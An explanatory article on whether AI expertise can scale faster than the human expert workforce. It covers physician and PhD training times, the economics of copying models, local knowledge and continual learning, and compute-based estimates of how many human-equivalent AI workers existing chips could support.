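# The scalability of AI expertise compared with human expert labour, and its physical limits

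## Human experts and trained models as sources of expertise

Expertise is the ability to reliably do the work that employers pay trained specialists to do. For most of history, a society that wanted more expertise had to educate more people. AI models, especially large language models, which read and write text, now do a growing share of this work. Unlike human experts, they can be copied, so a developer who has trained one model can run as many copies as the available computers allow. Many writers conclude that AI expertise can expand much faster than the human expert workforce. Whether they are right depends on what a copy can do, what it costs to run, and how quickly the world can build the chips, power supply and data centres that copies need.

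### How people become experts

Human experts in medicine and scientific research take many years to train. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Physicians and Surgeons* lists a bachelor's degree, four years of medical school, and three to nine years of supervised practice in internship and residency. Training after college therefore takes seven to 13 years, and a subspecialty adds one to three more. In research, the median person who received a US doctorate in 2024 had finished a bachelor's degree 8.6 years earlier, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Median years to research doctorate, by trend broad field of doctorate*. The figure was the same in 1974, so half a century of better libraries, computers and teaching has not shortened the path. The center puts the median age at the doctorate at 31.4, and in the biological and physical sciences more than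 half of new doctorate recipients with a definite position in the United States go on to further training in a postdoctoral post.

Once trained, a human expert can work only a limited number of hours, and in only one place at a time. I.M. Matters (2025), an internal medicine publication, reported a study in which full-time primary care physicians worked a median of 2,844 hours a year, or 61.8 hours a week. This came to 1.7 hours per patient per year, so at that rate about 1,700 patients take up all of a doctor's working time. In an American Medical Association survey summarised in *Doctors work fewer hours, but the EHR still follows them home* (Berg, 2025), physicians reported working 57.8 hours a week in 2024, with less than half of that time, 27.2 hours, spent on direct patient care.

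Human careers also end. Smith, Goldacre and Lambert (2018), in *Retirement ages of senior UK doctors*, surveyed the British medical graduates of 1974 and 1977 and found an average retirement age of 59.6. This somewhat understates career length because it excludes the 29% of respondents who were still working and had never retired. A physician who completes training in her early thirties has perhaps thirty years of practice ahead, and her successor has to start training from the beginning. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects about 23,600 openings for US physicians each year until 2034 but a net gain of only 24,300 jobs over the decade, so roughly nine in ten openings will be to replace somebody who has left.

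### How societies stretch human expertise

The obvious remedy is to train more people. According to *Addressing the Physician Workforce Shortage*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), US medical schools have raised enrolment by over 35% since 2002, and more than 30 new schools have opened. The AAMC still projects a shortage of 13,500 to 86,000 physicians by 2036, because it expects demand to grow faster than supply. It has an interest in the shortage, since it campaigns for public money for residencies. Larger medical schools help little unless hospitals also offer more residency places, and a bill that the AAMC supports would add 14,000 of these over seven years. Training also takes time from experienced physicians, who teach students and residents when they could be treating patients.

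The resulting growth is slow. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 3% more physicians in 2034 than in 2024. The number of research doctorates that US universities award each year has grown faster, by an average of 3.0% annually since 1958, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Doctorate Recipients from U.S. Universities*. At that rate, the yearly number doubles about every 23 years.

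Experts can also hand simpler work to people with less training. Berg describes a neurology practice that brought in a clinical pharmacist to do some of the neurologists' tasks, and a health system that trained medical assistants to take notes during gynaecological appointments. MDedge's *Physicians may retire en masse soon. What does that mean for medicine?* cites an estimate that the number of advanced practice nurses and physician assistants will more than double by 2034. Delegation frees some of each specialist's time, but the assistants need training too, and specialists still have to handle the hard cases.

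The third way is to write knowledge down. A textbook is non-rival, meaning that any number of people can use its contents at once without using them up. But a reader must still spend years turning the text into skill, and much skill is never written down. The economist Hanson (1994) observed in *If Uploads Come First* that people learn most jobs mainly by watching and working with colleagues. Conventional software goes further than books, since a tax program can apply rules that its user hasn't mastered. But software covers only what programmers have managed to state as explicit rules, and much of a specialist's judgement has proved hard to state that way.

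### How a model is trained once and run many times

A trained model resembles a human expert in that nobody writes its skill down as rules, but its owner can copy it exactly, like a program. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units somewhat shorter than a word on average. Its behaviour depends on its weights, typically many billions of numbers. In training, computers run the model over an enormous body of examples and repeatedly adjust the weights in the direction that would have improved its output. When training ends, the weights are a set of files, and anyone who copies those files has copied the model.

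Engineers count computation in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and measure a chip's speed in FLOP/s, or operations per second. Training compute is the computation used once to produce a model, and inference compute is the computation used each time the model runs. Generating a token takes about two FLOP for each weight used. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, uses 50 to 300 billion weights per token, which gives 100 to 600 billion FLOP. A worked example in Epoch AI's essay on models that developers train once and deploy many times uses a round figure of 10^26 FLOP for training. At 300 billion FLOP per token, the same amount of computation would in theory generate about 300 trillion tokens.

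An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own task and working context. The context holds the material for the task, such as a patient's records and the conversation so far. The context length is the number of tokens the instance takes into account at once. Two instances of the same model have the same weights, but their tasks and contexts may be entirely different. For example, one may draft a contract while the other looks for a fault in a program.

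Training a model takes far more hardware than running it. Epoch AI estimates that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, while running an instance takes a few dozen. In practice, each such group of GPUs can work on many tasks at once, so if each task is counted as a separate instance, there are far more instances than groups. This is how Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, can expect in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the hardware used to train a model will later run millions of instances of it, each able to work on an unrelated task.

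A trained model's weights are non-rival, like the contents of a textbook, because one person's use leaves no less for others. Running the model takes chips, and a chip that is busy with one job has less capacity for another. The researcher Carl Shulman made this distinction in an interview, *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023*, saying that software can spread freely once it exists, whereas with hardware it matters how much somebody actually spends. Most disputes about the scalability of AI expertise are about hardware.

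### Earlier writing on copyable minds

Hanson made this argument in 1994, before today's trained models existed. He imagined that engineers would learn to scan a human brain and run a working model of it on a computer before anyone knew how to write intelligent software from scratch. Copies of this model, which he called an upload, would need no upbringing or professional training, so their number could grow as fast as factories made hardware for them, provided that somebody paid. He wrote that the remaining limits would be economic and political.

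His example is an uploaded contract lawyer who agrees to be copied whenever the copy could earn enough to repay a loan for its hardware and still have a life worth living. If a few uploads reason like this and nobody stops them, they keep copying themselves until the wage for contract law falls close to the lowest that any of them will accept. Many of the original lawyers lose their work even though the total number of lawyers has risen, and copies of one person make up a large fraction of the profession.

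Hanson compared the economics of training uploads to that of software, where a large initial outlay precedes cheap reproduction. He later gave Gizmodo a formula for the wage in such a market: the cost of renting the hardware, plus the cost of training for the job divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to get at least two productive competitors into the trade. Leaving the last item aside, the cost of a copy is

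h + F/N

where h is the cost of hardware, F the cost of training and N the number of copies. With an invented training cost of one billion dollars, a thousand copies must each carry a million dollars of it, and a million copies only a thousand dollars. For a human specialist N is always one.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom argued that the marginal cost of copying an AI or an uploaded mind is near zero, "hardware aside", so artificial minds could quickly become very numerous. He also allowed that it might be more efficient to put the available computing power into a single, more capable system.

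In *The Duplicator* (2021), Karnofsky asks what would happen if a machine could copy people. He starts from the view that much of the economy revolves around a few people who are hard to replace and have more demands on their time than they can meet. Copies would relieve that shortage. They would also have ideas that raise output, and the extra output could be used to make more copies. In his illustration, 100 people produce 100 units of resources, making one duplicate takes ten units, and new ideas raise productivity by 5% a year. After a year there are 110 people producing 1.05 units each, and growth keeps accelerating. Karnofsky argues that a similar loop drove economic growth until richer societies began to have fewer children, though he concedes that economists dispute this. A sequel, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal (Final Section)*, extends the case to minds in software,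 which computers could copy instantly and accurately.

The scalability of AI expertise requires only that the supply of expert work can outgrow the supply of experts, which is much less than Karnofsky's accelerating growth. Hanson's lawyer and Karnofsky's duplicates are complete people who keep everything they learned at work, whereas a language model has only what training put into its weights. This made the early versions of the argument easier to defend in that respect. Even so, Hanson expected copies to need time to learn each new job, and thought that a large family of near-identical workers might do badly in trades that reward originality.

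### The argument in four premises

Applied to present-day models, the argument has four premises:

1. Copying a trained model costs almost nothing.
2. A running copy does expert work for less than an expert earns.
3. More copies produce more useful work.
4. The physical inputs, such as chips, electricity and buildings, can grow faster than the expert workforce.

If all four premises hold for a kind of work, its supply can grow as fast as computing hardware, and faster if the software comes to need less hardware. The number of human specialists, by contrast, grows by a few per cent a year or less.

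If each copy of a model needed its own training run, AI would lose most of its scaling advantage over human experts. The term F/N would stay at F, and an AI company would have to train each expert separately, as a medical school does, at great expense. The premise that copying is cheap is the most secure of the four, since duplicating files is routine. A milder and more plausible problem is that an exact copy would lack knowledge of the particular workplace, which each employer would have to supply.

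The second premise sets a cost threshold. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives the median pay of US physicians as at least $115 an hour. A model can fail to meet the threshold because it can't do the work reliably or because it needs too much inference compute. If the problem is compute, copies of the model would still be useful where no specialist is available. The AAMC reports that almost 74 million Americans live in areas the federal government classifies as short of primary care providers. AI would then fill gaps in the supply of experts but have little effect on the price of their work elsewhere.

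Epoch AI's essay assumes that doubling the number of copies of a model doubles output. It writes output as f(T, I) = g(T) × I, where T is training compute, I is inference compute and g(T) is the output per unit of inference compute for a model with that much training. It adds that developers can trade the two kinds of compute against each other, so that a model with ten times the training compute can do the same work with 10^c times less inference compute, where c is about 1, with substantial uncertainty. Output is then proportional to I × T^c. If c = 1, doubling both kinds of compute quadruples output, which is more than the third premise needs. Epoch AI acknowledges that the trade works only over a limited range, often a few orders of magnitude, and calls the linear relation between workers and output unrealistic. If extra copies mostly repeat one another's work or wait for something they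 cannot supply themselves, the number of copies can grow greatly while useful output barely increases.

The fourth premise concerns growth rates. In its estimate of how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy, Epoch AI notes that the human population cannot double in a year, whereas the stock of AI chips can. As one indication, it cites OpenAI's spending on compute, which rose from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025, but it warns that this growth may slow. One company's spending over one year is weak evidence for a claim about decades. If the physical inputs stopped growing quickly, the first three premises would still imply a large one-time increase in the supply of expert work, as models took over the tasks they could do on existing hardware. After that, supply would grow only as fast as factories, power plants and software efficiency allowed.

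### Quality, cost and speed of supply

The claims that AI expertise is as good as human expertise, that it is cheaper, and that its supply can grow faster each need separate evidence, though discussions often conflate them. A model's high score on a medical exam is evidence about quality, but it doesn't show how much an hour of the model's work costs or how many instances the world's chips can run. Likewise, falling prices don't show that the work is good enough for a hospital to accept.

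In practice, one of these claims can also hold without the others. A model that errs more often than a specialist may be worth running in great numbers where mistakes are easy to catch. A model that matches the specialist may need so much computation that hiring the specialist costs less. The supply of AI expertise can also grow faster than a profession while still being much smaller. If it started at 1% of the profession's output and doubled every year, it would overtake the profession in the seventh year, provided the profession stayed about the same size. The other two claims do depend on quality in one way, because the price and number of a model's copies represent the price and quantity of expertise only if the model does the task reliably.

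Epoch AI makes this distinction when it estimates that OpenAI has the hardware for several million digital workers. The estimate covers tasks the models can already perform, and Epoch AI says this does not mean OpenAI could do the jobs of several million employees.

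## What copying a model duplicates and what it leaves out

Copying a trained model's files duplicates its weights exactly, so the copy behaves like the original, apart from the randomness developers leave in its choice of words. The premise that copying costs almost nothing therefore holds for anything the weights contain. But an experienced specialist also brings memories of earlier cases, knowledge of a particular workplace and the authority to act there. An employer can get some of this by copying files, but has to get the rest another way.

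### Weights, memory, local knowledge and authority

An AI agent is a model that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching files or running programs. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a test of how agents learn from experience, describes a learner by its weights, θ, and its persistent state, s. The state is whatever the system keeps outside the weights, such as notes and records of earlier attempts. Experience, e, can change either of them. If the weights stay fixed, as they do in most models after training, an update U changes only the state:

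U(θ, s, e) = (θ, s′)

Copying θ alone gives an employer something like a new graduate, with general training and no history. Copying θ and s together duplicates one instance, including everything it has recorded. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) likens a system's code to DNA and its memory state to a lifetime's experience. Computers can copy both the code and the memory state without loss.

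Local knowledge is knowledge held in a workplace or by its people that nobody has recorded. Copying a model can't duplicate this knowledge until someone codifies it. The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because the knowledge it needs is scattered throughout the economy. Some of that knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it but can't fully state it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI can codify local knowledge that was once "tacit and inalienable", and that this changes who should hold the right to make decisions.

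*What fully automated firms will look like* makes a much stronger claim for copying. It describes a hypothetical Google with a million AI software engineers, each equal to the company's most celebrated human ones, "with all their skills, judgment, and tacit knowledge intact". The essay is explicitly about future systems that can do almost anything a person can. The claim is sound for such systems, because θ or s would contain whatever they had learned. But copying preserves only the tacit knowledge a model already has, and a model that has never worked at Google has little of the tacit knowledge specific to the company.

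Copying a model does not copy authority, which belongs to people and institutions. A medical licence, for example, is issued to one physician, who is responsible for her diagnoses. If an instance's notes contain a password to a hospital's records, a new instance given a copy of those notes can open the records, but nobody has authorised it to use them.

A single review can cover every exact copy of a model, whereas each physician must pass her own exams. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), which proposes a way for released models to keep learning, notes that a model's benchmark results, safety reviews and outside sign-offs all apply to one specific set of weights, which every exact copy shares. If a copy's weights change at work, those reviews no longer cover it. *In-Cell Learning* regards this loss of certification, more than the computing time, as the main drawback of letting deployed models learn.

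### Which advantages of digital intelligence are in use

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of AI systems over biological intelligence, all of which grow with computing power. Some are routine today, and others depend on further progress.

| Advantage | In use today | Not yet routine |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Models take in several books in seconds | Equally fast action in the physical world |
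| Internal processing speed | More chips let a model try more lines of reasoning at once | Much faster reasoning where each step depends on the last |
| Working memory and memorisation | Models have memorised large parts of the internet | A context length with no practical limit |
| Independence from particular hardware | The same model runs on different computers | Moving to another kind of computer in mid-task |
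| Lossless replication | Exact copies of weights, notes and saved conversations | Copies of skill that a model has absorbed into its weights at work |
| High-bandwidth sharing of experience | Instances read one another's records | Instances at work continuously pool changes to their weights |

The last two rows matter most for the supply of expertise. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, the computer scientist Hinton (2023) called human education slow and painful, and said that thousands of identical digital agents can study thousands of different datasets and then average what they have learned. Developers already train models this way. Because many groups of chips hold the same weights, they can process different examples and average the resulting adjustments.

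After training, most developers freeze the weights, and the averaging stops. According to Genewein and colleagues, today's models still lack continual learning, the ability to keep gaining competence from experience without losing earlier skills. For now, developers can update models in batches. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, describes how operators log robots' successes and failures, and engineers update the model offline and return the new version to use only after it passes tests on old and new tasks. A whole fleet can benefit from one robot's mistake, but only when the next version is released.

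Instances can share written experience much sooner, though more sharing does not always help. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) tested teams of AI research agents on speeding up small GPU programs. Programs from teams that shared experience and had specialised roles ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than those from agents working independently, and in 1.3% to 33.9% less time than those from teams that shared experience without specialised roles. These ranges imply that sharing without roles did worse than not sharing in at least one of the seven comparisons. *AReaL-RSI* warns that indiscriminate sharing can make agents settle too early on one approach.

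A record of another person's work may also leave out what made it succeed. Genewein and colleagues note that observing another agent's decisions is not always enough to learn how to make them. A log might show that a physician ordered no scan, but not that she had already examined the patient's abdomen by hand. A model trained on the log could learn that such patients need no scan.

### A new instance and an employee of ten years' standing

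A new instance of a model may be better at database programming in general than an analyst who has worked on one retailer's database for ten years, but it lacks his knowledge of that database. Suppose the database has a quirk used in one of the tests in *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026), and stores electronics prices in cents and all other prices in dollars. The analyst has known this for years, but the instance, if asked for last year's revenue by department, may write a query that looks correct and overstates electronics revenue a hundredfold. It could find the quirk by inspecting the data, but without stored notes the next instance would have to find it again.

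The instance could also be given the analyst's files. If he left behind 15,000 tokens of email, notes and old queries per working day, ten years of 220 days each would come to 33 million tokens. An instance with a context length of one million tokens could take in only about 3% of this at once, so it would have to search the files. A search for electronics prices may well turn up the note about cents, and the instance would then get the revenue right. But a search can't find what the analyst never wrote down, such as the fact that the head of purchasing leaves out returns when she says "sales". Having the files also wouldn't make the finance director trust the instance to sign off the figures.

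Old files can also mislead an agent. In Asawa and colleagues' database test, an agent answers 40 questions and scores higher if it needs fewer exploratory queries. Halfway through, a migration renames tables and reformats columns, which makes some of what the agent has learned false. The researchers often saw leading models keep relying on mistaken early assumptions, even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

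The full benchmark covers six kinds of work, including sales forecasting and software engineering. Asawa and colleagues ran each system with and without its accumulated experience, and measured the improvement as a share of the largest improvement possible. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context, scored 25.4%. Specialised memory software mostly did worse than keeping the whole history. The figure somewhat understates the systems' performance, because a perfect score is sometimes impossible. In a radio-monitoring task, it would require reporting channels before they had begun to transmit. Developers have also released stronger models since. Still, the best system gained almost nothing from experience on three of the six tasks, although experts had checked that there was something to learn.

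*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result. A small model attempted 109 tasks in four settings, including a code repository and a financial database, and each task was scored before the model could learn from it. The model succeeded 28.8% of the time without any memory of earlier tasks, and 49.4% of the time with records of its own earlier attempts in context. Training its weights on those attempts as well raised this only to 51.6%, so about nine-tenths of the total gain came from text that anyone could copy to another instance. With the records in context, the model looked things up less, but it also often skipped inspecting the current task and checking its answer. The additional training partly corrected this.

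Some employers have begun to assemble such records deliberately. China Services Info's *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* describes a gaming media company in Shandong that used the working habits and conversations of an employee who had resigned to build an AI clone of him, with his consent. An anonymous source at the company said the clone could answer routine questions, organise spreadsheets and prepare presentations, but was not as smart as the employee. This is one person's impression of one clone, but it fits the benchmark results, where records help with recurring work and leave much uncovered. *When workers become 'skills'* reports that Meta has recorded employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes to train AI systems. Such recordings may capture habits that people wouldn't think to write down, but they don't show the reasons for them.

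The need for local knowledge changes the cost of a copy. Hanson's formula put that cost at h + F/N, the hardware plus a share of the training. If gathering and checking one workplace's knowledge costs L, and M copies use it there, the cost per copy becomes

h + F/N + L/M

Suppose it costs $20,000 for a model to learn how a particular workplace operates. That is $20,000 per instance at a small firm running one instance, but $400 per instance at a larger firm running 50. The number of copies worldwide can grow with demand for the model, but the number at one workplace can grow only with the amount of work there. Copying is therefore most valuable for expertise that is the same everywhere, such as pharmacology or tax law, and less valuable where the job consists largely of knowing one organisation.

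### Why running a copy costs more than making one

A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, fills one terabyte, about as much as an ordinary hard drive holds. A ten-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in under 14 minutes. Starting another instance often requires no copying, because chips that already hold the weights can add the new task to those they are serving.

Running an instance of a model takes computation for every token, and the instance's context occupies memory on the chips for as long as the task is active. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, writes that AI labour can be replicated almost instantaneously and scaled at relatively low marginal cost. The model's files can be copied that quickly, but the low marginal cost depends on idle hardware. Once the chips are full, another instance must wait, displace other work or run on new chips.

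A workforce of AI instances could grow much faster than a human one, but the available computing hardware would limit its size. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors that sustaining Moore's law, the long-running exponential improvement in computer chips, takes about 18 times as many researchers today as in the 1970s. Expanding the human workforce that much took decades. If AI systems could do the research, Genewein and colleagues argue, a developer could probably run about 20 times as many instances within hours by giving them priority over other computing work, or within weeks by installing new hardware.

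The version that takes hours works only if the AI researchers start with a small share of the hardware. If they use 2% of a company's computing capacity, an 18-fold expansion takes 36%, and the additional 34 percentage points must come from other uses. If they already use more than about 5.6%, the company's whole capacity is too little. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) divides an AI company's computing among serving customers, research to make models more capable, and safety research. The company could take chips for the new researchers from any of these, but it would then lose sales, make slower progress or do weaker safety work. The version that takes weeks assumes that the company can obtain chips and has a building and electricity ready for them.

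Efficiency gains would free capacity without taking it from anyone, but more slowly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the 18-fold expansion would take a little over a year at constant cost, using a growth rate of tenfold a year. They acknowledge that this rate includes rising investment, so it doesn't hold cost constant. Their conservative figure, which excludes rising investment, is a fourfold annual reduction in running costs. At that rate, the expansion would take about two years. By comparison, the number of US researchers took seven decades to grow 100-fold, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They expect that full automation of AI research could bring the same growth in its workforce within months or years.

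More researchers also want to run more experiments. Genewein and colleagues limit their argument to the thinking part of research, and Chan and colleagues list the computing needed for experiments among the things that could slow AI progress. In AI research, experiments run on the same kinds of chips as the AI researchers themselves. *A Society of Researchers* (Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone, 2026) describes a population of ten thousand AI research agents that shared one pool of computing. The pool was evidently too small for all the work the agents could do, so lead agents competed for grants of computing through written proposals and independent review, much as human scientists compete for funding. One of the agents' labs reported a way to train a language model to the same quality with about 30% less computing, but the other labs that tested the method disagreed about whether it worked.

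### Increasing returns from training once

A developer with more chips can also use them to train a better model, and every copy of that model benefits. Epoch AI's formula for this effect, in which output is proportional to I × T^c, follows from two assumptions. The first is that output doubles with the number of copies, f(T, I) = g(T) × I. The second is that a developer can divide training compute T by any factor x and keep output the same by multiplying inference compute I by x^c:

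f(T, I) = f(T/x, I × x^c)

Since x can be any factor, we can set it equal to T. The right-hand side becomes f(1, I × T^c), which equals g(1) × I × T^c by the first assumption. This gives the formula, because g(1) is a constant. Doubling both kinds of compute multiplies output by 2^(1+c), so output rises fourfold if c = 1 but only about 2.8-fold if c = 0.5.

Epoch AI illustrates the case of c = 1 with four models:

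| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Inference compute (FLOP) | Total (FLOP) | Relative output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 1 |
| B | 1 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 2 |
| C | 2 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^26 | 3 × 10^26 | 2 |
| D | 2 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | 4 × 10^26 | 4 |

Suppose a developer doubles the compute used to run a model and runs twice as many copies, which doubles total output. If the developer also doubles the training compute, and the better-trained model does twice as much work with the same inference compute, total output is four times the original with twice the total compute. A medical school can't do this, because doubling doctors' hours means paying to educate twice as many doctors, which only doubles output.

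I and T respond at different speeds. A developer can raise I within hours by reassigning chips, but raising T means training a new model, and Chan and colleagues note that a training run can take three months or more. Training also adds little local knowledge. If a retailer stores some prices in cents, for example, even a model trained with twice the compute would detect this only by checking. The assumption that twice as many copies do twice as much work is also questionable, particularly because exact copies tend to make the same mistakes. Epoch AI also holds prices constant, although a large increase in the supply of some kind of work would normally lower its price.

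Developers can use more compute in training to reduce the compute needed for inference, or the reverse. They can train a small model for longer than would be efficient if only training compute mattered, and then use less compute for every token it generates. Distillation, which trains a smaller model on a more capable one's outputs, has a similar effect. In the other direction, a less trained model can reason at greater length, or produce many answers from which a checking procedure picks the best. Each technique has limits, so the trade works only within a limited range. A very small model can't hold everything a specialist needs, however long its training, and producing many answers doesn't help if none is right or nobody can tell which one is.

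Returns can still increase under this restriction, as long as training and inference grow in proportion. Suppose that c = 1 and that the trade works only while training compute is between one and four times inference compute. We start with four units of training and one of inference. Halving the training and doubling the inference gives two units of each and leaves output unchanged. Cutting inference from two units to half a unit then means running a quarter as many copies, so output falls to a quarter. Both inputs are now half their starting amounts, so halving both has quartered output. Reversing these steps shows that doubling both quadruples output, and the ratio of training to inference stays within the permitted range throughout.

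Epoch AI also applies the model to an imagined economy in which AI systems make the chips they run on. Each time the chip stock doubles, T doubles too, which multiplies the stock's growth rate by 2^c, so growth keeps accelerating. The example assumes that chips never wear out and that all output goes into making more of them.

Such acceleration can't continue indefinitely, because every product takes some minimum amount of computation. Epoch AI puts the minimum for an original token at about one FLOP. If each doubling of training compute halves the inference compute needed for the same output (c = 1), a model that now uses 300 billion FLOP per token would reach that minimum after about 38 doublings. In practice the gains would end much earlier, when further training no longer improves performance on the task. After that, doubling the number of chips can at most double the output.

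## Counting AI workers in units of human labour

To compare AI capacity with a human workforce, researchers convert it into human-equivalent workers. One human-equivalent worker is the AI capacity that does in a day what one person would do in a working day, on tasks the AI can do. The number of such workers, N, is

N = C / d

where C is the capacity available for running models and d is the capacity needed to match one person's working day. Both must be in the same unit, usually tokens or FLOP per day. If a company's chips can generate a trillion tokens a day, and matching one person's day takes a million tokens, the company has the capacity of a million human-equivalent workers.

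Outsiders can estimate how much hardware a large developer has to within a factor of about two, but estimates of d differ by a factor of more than a thousand depending on the method.

### Three ways to measure a working day

One method starts from the computing power of the human brain. In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith judged that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. Over 24 hours, that is 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP. This method doesn't depend on any particular model, so forecasters can apply it to systems that nobody has built. But nobody knows how much computation a brain does, and if it were 10^14 FLOP/s, the same chips would support ten times as many workers.

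A second method uses the speed of human thought, which Epoch AI takes to be about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Epoch AI uses thought rather than speech or writing because people think far more than they say or write. A typing speed of 50 words a minute would give only 32,000 tokens a day. The method assumes that a model gets as much done with each token as a person does.

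The third method is to observe models at work. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, has estimated how long each of a collection of software tasks takes a person, mostly by timing human contractors. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour working day. Only this method measures how many tokens a model uses to finish a task, though the tasks are all in software and related fields.

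At 300 billion FLOP per token, a mid-range figure for GPT-5, the three methods compare as follows:

| Method | Basis | Tokens per working day |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | 10^15 FLOP/s for 24 hours | About 290 million |
| Thought | 380 words a minute for 8 hours | About 240,000 |
| Timed tasks | 100,000 to 1 million tokens per human hour | 800,000 to 8 million |

### The estimate for OpenAI in 2025

In October 2025, Epoch AI used the second and third methods to estimate how many digital workers OpenAI could deploy. It first estimated the company's daily token output in two ways:

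1. From press reports, it put OpenAI's hardware at the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia GPU, with about 44% of it, or 480,000, running models. Chips that run models reach only 5% to 30% of their rated speed, so this hardware does about 10^25 FLOP a day. At 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token, that is roughly 17 to 100 trillion tokens.
2. From usage figures, it estimated that ChatGPT sends 4 billion messages a day, averaging 4,000 tokens each. Adding a quarter as much again for software that other companies build on OpenAI's models gives 20 trillion tokens.

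Epoch AI combined the two figures into a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. The second measures what customers used, so it leaves out what idle chips could have produced.

Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers, and dividing it by the range from the timed tasks gives 2.4 to 24 million. Epoch AI was unsure how much human thought a GPT-5 token is worth, so it again combined the two results. Its median estimate was 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

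Epoch AI also used the brain method, dividing 10^25 FLOP by 8.6 × 10^19 to get about 116,000 workers, which it rounds to 100,000. The result is low because the computation a brain is assumed to do in a day would be enough for GPT-5 to generate 290 million tokens, while even the timed tasks that used the most tokens imply only 8 million a day. For work that models already do, the observed token counts are better evidence. The brain figure may be more relevant to future systems that can do everything a person can, since these might need much more computation per hour than GPT-5.

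Forecasters who don't know how much hardware a developer has can estimate it from a training run and assume that the developer will later run the model on the same chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP that lasts 100 days needs 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. At 300 billion FLOP per token, the same chips could generate 3.3 trillion tokens a day. This would support 14 million workers if counted by the speed of human thought, or 400,000 to 4 million if counted by the timed tasks. Amodei follows the same reasoning in expecting training hardware to run millions of instances. The estimate may be too high, because chips usually achieve less of their rated speed when they generate text than when they train a model, or too low, because the developer may have many chips that it didn't use in the training run.

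### World capacity in 2026

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates C for Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. It uses the chips' speed and memory to calculate how many tokens they could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, an openly available model. The result depends on how much text the model must read first. With 8,000 tokens of input for every 1,000 of output, the chips could generate 20 billion tokens a second. With 25,000 tokens of input they could generate 6 billion, and with 128,000 only 500 million.

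The table below converts these figures into numbers of workers, which Epoch AI does not do. It uses the 100,000 to 1 million tokens per human hour observed for GPT-5, a reasonable stand-in for Kimi K2.6 because the two models score close to each other on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The calculation assumes that chips run 24 hours a day and people work eight. In the bottom right cell, for example, 500 million tokens a second is 43 trillion a day. At 1 million tokens per human hour, a worker's day equals 8 million tokens, which gives 5.4 million workers.

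| Input per request | Workers at 100,000 tokens per human hour | Workers at 1 million tokens per human hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 2.2 billion | 220 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 650 million | 65 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 54 million | 5.4 million |

The range is therefore roughly 5 million to 2 billion workers. The length of the input changes the result by a factor of 40, and the number of tokens per human hour changes it by a factor of ten. The two tend to rise together, because jobs that require a lot of reading usually require many tokens. To that extent, the two ends of the range describe different kinds of work on the same chips, such as answering short questions and repairing a large program.

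Much of the 40-fold spread comes from counting only the tokens the model writes. With the longest requests, the chips process 129 tokens for every one they write, against nine with the shortest. If we count input as well, capacity is about 65 billion tokens a second for the longest requests and 180 billion for the shortest, a difference of less than threefold. We must then also count input in the number of tokens each worker uses. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference demand* cites costs from real analyst work, such as building financial models, that suggest 7 to 30 million tokens of both kinds per eight-hour day. This gives 190 million to 2.2 billion workers. The low end is over thirty times higher than in the table, for the same chips.

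All of these figures assume that every GB200 and GB300 is used to run models and none is used for research or training. Including the other 60% of the world's computing power would multiply them by at most 2.5. Epoch AI expects capacity to grow by a factor of 3.4 each year, so figures for the end of 2026 would be higher. Running models larger than Kimi K2.6 would lower the figures.

*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) gives a much smaller estimate, 6.8 million AI workers worldwide in early 2026. It counts 57.6 million output tokens per 160-hour month, or 360,000 per hour, as one worker, which is not unusual. But one of its three methods starts with the main AI providers' combined annual revenue, about $90 billion, and calculates how many workers' tokens that money would buy. This measures how much AI work customers pay for, which can be far less than the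 chips could do.

### Newer hardware figures

Epoch AI has since improved its estimates of developers' hardware. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, covers five developers at the end of 2025 and measures their computing power in H100 equivalents (H100e). One H100e is 1,979 trillion operations a second at 8-bit precision, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI's main estimate for OpenAI is 1.74 million H100e, based on how many Nvidia chips of each generation the company's disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of electrical capacity would power. A separate calculation from OpenAI's spending on cloud computing gave 1.64 million H100e.

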